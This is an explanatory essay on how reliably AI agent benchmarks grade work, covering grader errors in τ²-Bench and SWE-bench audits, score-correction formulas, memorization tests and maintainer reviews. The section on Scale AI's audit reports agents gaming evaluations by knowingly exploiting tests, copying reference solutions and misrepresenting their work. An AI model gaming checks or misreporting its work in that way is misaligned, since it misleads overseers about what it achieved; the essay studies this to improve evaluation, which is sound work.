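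The researchers ran Kimi K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the others. Three experts then read the complete transcripts, including each tool call, its result and any change to the environment, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They settled their disagreements afterwards. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Wrong verdicts |
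|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All four | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The paper separates false fails from false passes only for τ²-Bench. The experts counted eight false fails (7.1% of tasks) and three false passes (2.7%), which would make the agent's correct score about 4.5 points higher. The totals for the other three benchmarks don't show whether the official scores were too high or too low.

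In one of the false fails, a customer cancels two flight bookings and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The grader rejects the run because the reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In one of the false passes, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without attempting either return. The grader accepts this because the database hasn't changed. The same weakness let the trivial agent score 38% on the original τ-bench.

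LiveMCPBench's default grader has a language model write new criteria for each task on every run, and then has a model judge the run against them. Over 23 complete reruns of the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had an independent 69% chance of passing on each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Some of the variation came from the agent, which also behaved differently each time, but the experiment can't show how much. A five-point difference between two single runs on this test is very weak evidence that one system is better than the other.

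The experts' verdicts also deserve some caution. If all three read every transcript, each spent under four minutes per transcript. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before discussion. The flight example also seems out of place in a sample that the paper describes as retail tasks.

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose that programs check every fact they can, such as whether a file exists. A language model would judge only qualities like the clarity of a reply, and could not overrule a failed check. They built a benchmark on this principle, Tool-Veritas, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed runs that the experts had passed. The result is promising, but the researchers tested their own design on their own tasks, which may be easier to grade.

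### How SWE-bench works

The most widely discussed audits concern SWE-bench, which turns past repairs to open-source software into tasks. Each task starts from an issue, a public report of a bug or a missing feature, in one of 12 Python projects. The programmers who resolved the issue also added or changed some tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must write its own fix. It sees neither the tests nor the original repair, known as the gold patch.

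The grader then runs two sets of tests on the agent's version. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set passed on the old code and are rerun to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

Programmers write these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests may miss mistakes in other solutions. In one task, a plotting library mishandles missing values when fitting a curve. The test covers only the case where both coordinates are missing, so the grader accepted a patch that stops with an error when just one is missing.

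Tests can also depend on choices that do not appear in the issue. In one SWE-bench task, the agent must make a program read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer chose. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. In August 2024, it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

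### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of all the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

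OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%). It audited the tasks most likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 362 tasks it did not audit may include more faulty ones.

If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the record of 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of details from its training data. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training, and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

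Epoch AI had estimated a much lower error rate in June 2025. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid. About 6% of the benchmark is faulty if that rate holds for all 85 tasks, and 10% if it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved. They estimated an overall error rate of 5% to 10%.

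OpenAI's 16% is probably the more accurate estimate of the share of tasks that reject correct work, because more people examined more tasks. Differences in strictness may explain part of the gap, though Brand and Denain also say that they judged strictly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows the label "Flawed" beside the old estimate. Both audits focused on tasks that agents failed, so they had little chance of detecting false passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that accept a wrong fix.

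SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. In a full audit described on the same page, an estimated 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026, about four and a half months after recommending the benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the task description calls for one space but the hidden test expects two.

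OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. When it switched to another test, the index score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76. That agent had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

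Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 27% to 34% of tasks were impossible, no model could score above 73%, yet the best had reached 80.3%. That model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agent-assisted review classed as broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accept incomplete fixes, a fault the engineers saw as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review in only 4.1%. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing details. The audit doesn't provide enough information to tell whether a fair score for that model would be higher or lower than 80.3%.

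### How reliable the auditors are

Auditors often disagree about whether a verdict is wrong. The computer-use audit that attributed 16 of 150 recorded failures to grader errors also found seven impossible tasks, for instance because a website required visitors to prove they were human. Two groups of people and two language models separately reviewed 104 of the 150 runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. One group judged 20.2% of the failure verdicts to be wrong, the other group and GPT-5.5 each put the share at 13.5%, and Claude Sonnet put it at 7.7%.

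Auditors also miss more errors when they have only a text log. When *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* tested the two models without screenshots, one detected 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other 6 instead of 10. This is a good argument for publishing complete records of runs.

Language models make audits much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that checking 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. In a scientific benchmark, the same method found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators then confirmed.

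Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those testing agents and tool use. People who checked 56 of these reported faults fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. On that evidence, perhaps 15% to 19% of the agent tasks have a real major fault of the kind Claude can find. Claude also misses some faults; on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, an earlier model found 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had independently corrected.

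Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This suggests that faults in these two tests lower scores more than they raise them. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing hard tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

An audit that measures both kinds of error allows readers to correct a score. Let t be the true share of good attempts, f the false-pass rate among bad attempts, and g the false-fail rate among good ones. The grader accepts all but a share g of the good attempts, plus a share f of the bad ones:

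observed = t(1 − g) + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives:

t = (observed − f) / (1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. The same observed score can lead to very different corrected ones:

| Observed score | False-pass rate f | False-fail rate g | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 85% |

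Few audits supply both rates, but Tool-Veritas does. The experts judged 365 of the 420 runs to be good, and the grader rejected 19 of them, so g is 0.052. The grader accepted none of the 55 bad runs, so f is 0. Correcting for these rates raises the observed success rate from 82.4% to 86.9%. The estimate of f is uncertain, because a grader that accepts 5% of bad runs on average could still accept none out of 55.

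An error rate measured on one agent may not apply to another. An agent that does nothing makes only bad attempts, but τ-bench passes 38% of them on airline tasks. Applying that rate (f = 0.38) to the GPT-4o agent that scored 35% would give a negative estimate of its success rate. Error rates also depend on coding style, since a strict test penalises agents that write unusual but correct code.

It is also important to know what an error rate is a share of. The computer-use audit found that 10.7% of recorded failures were false fails. This is not g, which would be the share of good attempts that the grader rejected. When the rates are shares of verdicts, the calculation is different. If a is the share of recorded passes that are wrong and b the share of recorded failures that are wrong, then:

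t = observed × (1 − a) + (1 − observed) × b

The two formulas can move a score in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues give a worked example for BIRD, a test of writing database queries in which 11.65% of a sample of answer keys were wrong. They effectively set both a and b to 11.65%, which lowers the leading score from 74.9% to 69%. Setting f and g to 11.65% instead would raise the 74.9% to 82%. Neither result is quite right, because the share of wrong keys is not the same as the share of wrong verdicts. But a wrong key is more likely to cause a good query to be marked wrong than a bad one to be marked right, so the true score was probably above 74.9%.

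Such corrections would require designers to have people judge separate random samples of each agent's passing and failing runs. Designers should also remove impossible tasks from the benchmark before anyone applies the formula, since attempts at them are not evidence about ability.

### What a sound grader leaves open

Even if every test in SWE-bench Verified were flawless, the score would apply only to the benchmark's own tasks, which are mostly small repairs to well-known Python projects. Brand and Denain report that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks and five projects supply over 80%. The developers who reviewed the tasks expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, but professional programmers also design new features, reorganise old code, and work out what vague requests mean.

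Making a benchmark easier to grade can make it less like real work. The reviewers who created SWE-bench Verified rejected over two thirds of the original tasks, largely because the issue was unclear or the tests were unfair. A programmer could solve some of the unclear issues by asking a colleague what they meant. Removing them made the verdicts more trustworthy, but it also removed much of the ambiguity that engineers deal with every day.

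## Checks on how passing runs got their answers

Even when a grader works correctly, a pass doesn't prove that the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The model may be repeating a solution from its training data, or the agent may have found the answer during the run or satisfied the grader in some other way without solving the task. Researchers question the model or compare its results on old and new tasks to detect remembered answers, but they have to read the records of passing runs to detect answers found during the run.

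### Testing what a model remembers

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for details that a model could hardly know unless it had seen the solution. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Source of the tasks | Correct file named | Same, without reports that mention file paths or imports |
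|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its text gives a higher range for the newer tasks, but still below SWE-bench Verified.

The evidence for memory is the decline down the table rather than the 76%, because a programmer who knows a project well could also guess many of the files. Some of the decline, however, comes from the screening of SWE-bench Verified, which removed unclear bug reports. A clear report makes the file easier to guess.

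In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real repair had changed and asked the models to rewrite them. They measured what share of five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the real code. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. In a third test, the models saw only the code that came before each repair. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model. The paper does not compare these last results with results on newer tasks, and a model can sometimes guess a short passage.

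A model that has memorized part of an answer might have passed without it, as when an agent that remembers which file to edit could have found it with two searches. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much memory affects the score. They first revealed bug reports to each model piece by piece, and human experts noted any task detail that the model gave before the prompt revealed it. Every model did this on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and gave parts of the actual repair or the tests on more than 18%.

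The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the code near the fault without changing its behavior. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They still graded the results with the original tests.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
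| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6 to 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered them by at most 2. Familiar names seem to save agents a lot of searching. On one Django task, an agent submitted the same repair with and without the disguise, but took 217 actions with it and 37 without.

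Strange names might also make code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small. Under either explanation, the model would probably score closer to the disguised result on a company's private code.

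### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Researchers can also check for memorized answers by comparing an agent's success on tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from bug reports dated 2024 or later. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the open-source agent OpenHands solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the new tasks, the best result on them. Memorization can't account for all of this 24-point difference, because the new tasks come from 93 projects instead of 12 and were selected automatically, without anyone removing unclear reports and unfair tests.

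The same doubt arises outside software. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well models predicted which late-stage cancer trials would be completed. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.84 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on trials resolved after its cutoff. The paper acknowledges that these trials may just be harder to predict.

It also describes a better check, which compares two models with different cutoffs. If memory matters, the model with the later cutoff should have a larger lead on trials resolved between the two cutoffs than on trials neither could have seen. Harder trials should affect both models, so they are less likely to produce this pattern. However, only 43 trials were recent enough for the second group, and only nine of those had stopped early, so the check can detect only large effects.

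Some benchmarks show no clear effect of memorization. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings. An agent using GPT-5 scored 62 on easy tasks from before its training cutoff and 62 on those from after it. The corresponding scores were 39 and 32 on medium tasks, and 18 and 23 on hard ones. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on compiler bugs fixed after the models' release as on older ones. SWE-bench Verified is probably an unusually bad case, given its famous projects and years of public discussion.

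### Refreshed and private tasks

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to keep replacing the tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that automatically collects recent bug reports and their fixes from open-source projects. Each model runs five times in the same simple harness. The public leaderboard marks a result in red if any of its tasks are older than the model.

SWE-rebench (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 first on the tasks from February 2026, with 65.3%. But the set has only 57 tasks, and the top 21 systems are within eight points of each other, so much of their order could be due to chance.

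Scores from different months are also hard to compare. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% in January and 57.4% in February, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook it. These gains don't show that either model improved, because the tasks were new and the designers had also removed an 80-step limit, dropped the worked example from the prompt and begun to supply the function names that some tests require. More than 60 older entries have no February score.

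New tasks do not stay new for long. By June 2026, SWE-rebench had published 860 tasks, which later models could train on (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an AI company may have private access to material before its public date. *CoArena* (2026) cuts the delay between writing a task and testing agents on it to seconds (45 in its example), so the main remaining risk is that a user repeats an earlier public task. But only two agents attempt each task, and there is no common set of tasks on which to compare all the agents.

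A private benchmark can keep the same tasks for years, so its scores remain comparable. But outsiders can't check it for faults, which is a serious loss because auditors have found many in public benchmarks. The tasks also aren't fully private if the model runs on its maker's servers, because the maker receives every task. One compromise is to publish tasks as they retire and run a few older models on each new set to measure the change in difficulty. This correction is limited because the measured change can depend on the model. Of the two Kimi models, one gained 14 points between months and the other gained 21.

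### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

New or secret tasks do not stop an agent from finding an answer during the run. An agent can pass many current benchmarks without doing the tasks they set. In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI, the company that released SWE-Bench Pro, examined how often this happens. Their paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, divided into 29 groups with one model and one benchmark each.

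Each passing run was given one of three labels. A pass is legitimate, the default label, if the agent solved the task, and unearned if it did not. It is an unearned violation if the record also shows that the agent knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. In one unearned pass that was not a violation, the agent wrote all seven tests the user wanted but put them in a new file instead of the required one, and the grader didn't detect this.

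A program first searched each record for suspicious actions. A language model then read the record and chose a label, and a second model challenged that label. If the first label was "legitimate", the second model looked for a violation without seeing that label. If it was one of the other two, the second model read the first model's reasoning and checked whether the evidence supported it. When the two disagreed, a different model decided. These disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

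Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 34 (87%) when the choice was between legitimate and unearned, and on 31 (79%) when they used all three labels. Most of the runs were of one kind, so with two labels they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 with two labels and 0.54 with three. One researcher was consistently stricter than the other.

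The models' verdicts matched the human verdicts on all 31 runs where the two people agreed. But those were the easier cases, and a judge with a true error rate of nearly 10% could still get all 31 right.

### Violation rates

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the models had all passed, except that the newest models had passed only some of them:

| Model | Matched tasks passed | Tasks with a confirmed violation | Rate | 95% interval |
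|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The violation rates rose steeply and then fell in the newest models. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment. They warn that the setups differed in harness and in what the agents could reach during a run, which could explain part of the fall. The different numbers of tasks matter less, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

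Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. A single bad attempt counts against a task, so the extra attempts would tend to raise Opus 4.7's rate. The difference in attempts therefore doesn't explain why Fable 5's rate was higher.

The sample of tasks was probably not typical of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 of its tasks, although the best score on the whole benchmark has only recently reached 80%. The rates above therefore shouldn't be applied to published scores. GPT-5.1 Codex's low violation rate excludes 29 unearned passes that lacked enough evidence of deliberate exploitation. Including them, 30% of its passes were unearned.

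Violations were much rarer on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Matched tasks per model | Confirmed violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | 184–295 | 0–4% | 1–5% |
| SWE Atlas (writing software tests) | 41–50 | 0–10% | 0–14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67–78 | 0–13% | 0–13% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 21–24 | 4–13% | 4–48% |

The 48% is for Fable 5, which had ten unearned passes out of 21. Only two of the ten were confirmed violations, so weak grading seems to have inflated the score on this benchmark more than deliberate exploitation did. In earlier METR research that Luo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 exploited the test in 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. A violation rate therefore describes a model on a particular benchmark and setup, not a fixed trait of the model.

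Unearned passes can also reverse a ranking. On the full sample of 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the older model, Fable 5, officially passed 52 (74%) and Fable 5.1 passed 36 (51%). Excluding passes with confirmed violations, Fable 5 passed 13 of the 70 (19%) and Fable 5.1 passed 32 (46%).

Subtracting every violation gives 19%, which is a lower limit on Fable 5's ability because an agent that takes a shortcut might have solved the task without it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions on 351 tasks it had passed. Without access to those solutions, it still passed 237 of them (68%). If Fable 5 could also have solved 68% of the tasks where it took a shortcut, its corrected score would be about 56%, though this is only an illustration.

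### Repairing the task and running it again

Luo and colleagues propose a maintenance cycle. Auditors read the passing runs, find what made an unearned pass possible and make the smallest change that prevents it. They replay the old run to confirm that it no longer works, and check that a correct solution still passes. Agents then attempt the repaired task afresh, and the same judges examine any new passes.

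The researchers tried this on three tasks from two benchmarks. One task asks for a computer model of an industrial robot, and three language models had passed it by obtaining an existing description of the robot. After the repair, each language model had three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, with a legitimate solution, and the others never passed, so the repaired task was much harder but still possible.

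Another case shows why replaying the old run isn't enough to test a repair. The first repair blocked the recorded shortcut, yet one of seven new attempts still reached the protected material. After a second repair, two models made four attempts each, and none reached it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the chance of reaching the material were still one in seven, all eight attempts would fail 29% of the time.

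Dan and colleagues applied a similar process to all of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible faults. When one engineer changed a task's instructions, a second who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The researchers also restricted what agents could access during a run and graded each solution in a fresh environment.

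On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks, Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, all above the best earlier score on the original, 80.3%. Preventing unearned passes should lower scores, but repairing tasks that rejected good work should raise them. The second effect seems to have been larger for these models. On 51 especially hard tasks, the scores of the 11 systems tested still ranged from 52.9% to 98%.

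Dan and colleagues describe another team's repair of SWE-Bench Pro, which changed 102 tasks and blocked access to leaked solutions. After the repair, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by 23 percentage points.

Neither repair removes the risk of contamination. Dan and colleagues kept the original projects and reference solutions, which had been public long before the newest models appeared, so some of the 99.4% may come from memory. Stronger agents may also find new shortcuts, as the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warns about its own repair of the benchmark in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

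Some designers now build audits into their benchmarks. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software tasks, a language model helped review all 1,300 runs and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. *TestJack* (2026) describes agents that inspect passing code and write new tests to expose any faults they find. A separate agent checks each new test against the task's instructions before keeping it, because a test that requires more than the instructions do would fail good work.

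## Expert review of work that passed automatic tests

An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still write code that nobody would use as it stands. In an open-source project, the maintainers (the programmers responsible for the code) review each proposed change before they merge it into the project. They check that it works, but they also want it to be documented, readable and in the project's usual style. The tests in a benchmark like SWE-bench check that the code works but little of the rest. METR has twice compared test results with human reviewers' verdicts, and the reviewers were much stricter.

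### Fifteen changes reviewed by hand

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an agent's work on 18 tasks from two large code repositories, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, couldn't see the developers' tests. It passed them in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

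METR's staff then read one randomly chosen run from each of 15 tasks and judged that none was fit to merge without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, but those four had many of the same faults as the others:

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
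| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as brittle or long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

In one passing run, the agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The function worked, but the agent had written too few tests and too little documentation, broken the formatting rules and ignored an existing function that did part of the job. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. The average for passing runs was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. Such unfinished work could still save a developer time.

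Four passing runs is a very small sample. If half of all passing runs were fit to merge, all four in a sample this size would still be unfit 6% of the time. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers knew they were reading an agent's work. Better instructions might have prevented some of the faults, since the prompt didn't mention the projects' documentation. But it did tell the agent to run any style checks, and about three quarters of the runs still had style errors.

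### Blind review by maintainers

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They judged 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5.

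The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should not object to missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the agents.

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Dividing a model's acceptance rate by 68% adjusts for this strictness, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the formula auditors use to correct for grading errors, with a false-fail rate of 0.32 and a false-pass rate of zero.

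After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages across the five models:

| | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers, raw | 23% | 39% |
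| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted | 33% | 58% |

The automatic score was about three quarters higher than the share of tasks finished to the maintainers' standard, even after allowing for how strict they were.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because METR treats the 68% as exact. With 47 human changes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept bad work, which *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives reason to doubt. It examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster, and nine of them brought no significant gain or made it slower. If METR's maintainers accepted one bad change in ten, the 58% in the last row of the table would fall to 51%.

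Faulty tests, by contrast, may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because METR counts every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. In a small check covering 27 tasks, METR found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. But the changes in that check weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found faults in about 16% of its tasks, so some of the changes that failed were probably good work.

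### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two are serious because they mean the tests wrongly passed the change. A quality problem may take only minutes to fix. The 24-point gap therefore includes both grading errors and working code that isn't yet acceptable.

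Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

The maintainers' strictness about details explains at most part of the gap. They also rated how close each change was to being ready to merge, and gave about 85% of the human changes at least 80%. Even when METR counted every change rated 80% or higher as a success, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

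The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

### Whether the gap is growing

The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn, the gap between the automatic score and the acceptance rate appeared to narrow.

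Even a real increase in the gap would not show that passing work was getting worse. If a constant 58% of passing changes were good enough, the gap would be 42% of the automatic score and would grow whenever that score did. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months apart, the automatic score on these tasks rose from about 32% to 66%. That rise alone would widen the gap by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed.

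The difference looks larger when converted into a time horizon. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on 50-minute tasks when graded by the tests, but on 8-minute tasks when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

METR doesn't interpret these results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. Nobody had tuned the agents' instructions to each project's style, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The study also used one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

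### Newer models

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it partly in response to METR's findings. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their own standards into a rubric, a list of criteria for judging each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to be fit to merge, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, only affect the score.

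The instructions include each project's guidelines on testing and style, so an agent that ignores them can't be excused for not knowing them. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with these scores:

| Set of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| 50 hardest | 13.4% |
| 100 hardest | 34.3% |
| All 150 | 51.8% |

The 13.4% score is a poor guide to ordinary work because Cognition selected those tasks for their difficulty. The three scores imply an average of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks. The share of changes that meet every blocker must also be at least as high as the score, since a change that meets them all can still lose points on the other criteria. But Cognition gives no score for human programmers, so its results can't be adjusted against a human baseline like METR's 68%.

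Some of the blockers are subtle. In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, but a later change to the new function could separate the first line of a warning from the rest. This solution fails the rubric, although another maintainer might well accept it.

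More indirect evidence comes from software that looks for flaws in code. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 on 71 tasks that both solved, and a newer DeepSeek model with an older one on 56. The newer models solved more tasks overall, but their working solutions were not consistently better. On one of the two measures of code quality, most comparisons showed no difference at all, so the tools may be too coarse to detect what a maintainer would notice.

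### Disagreement between reviewers

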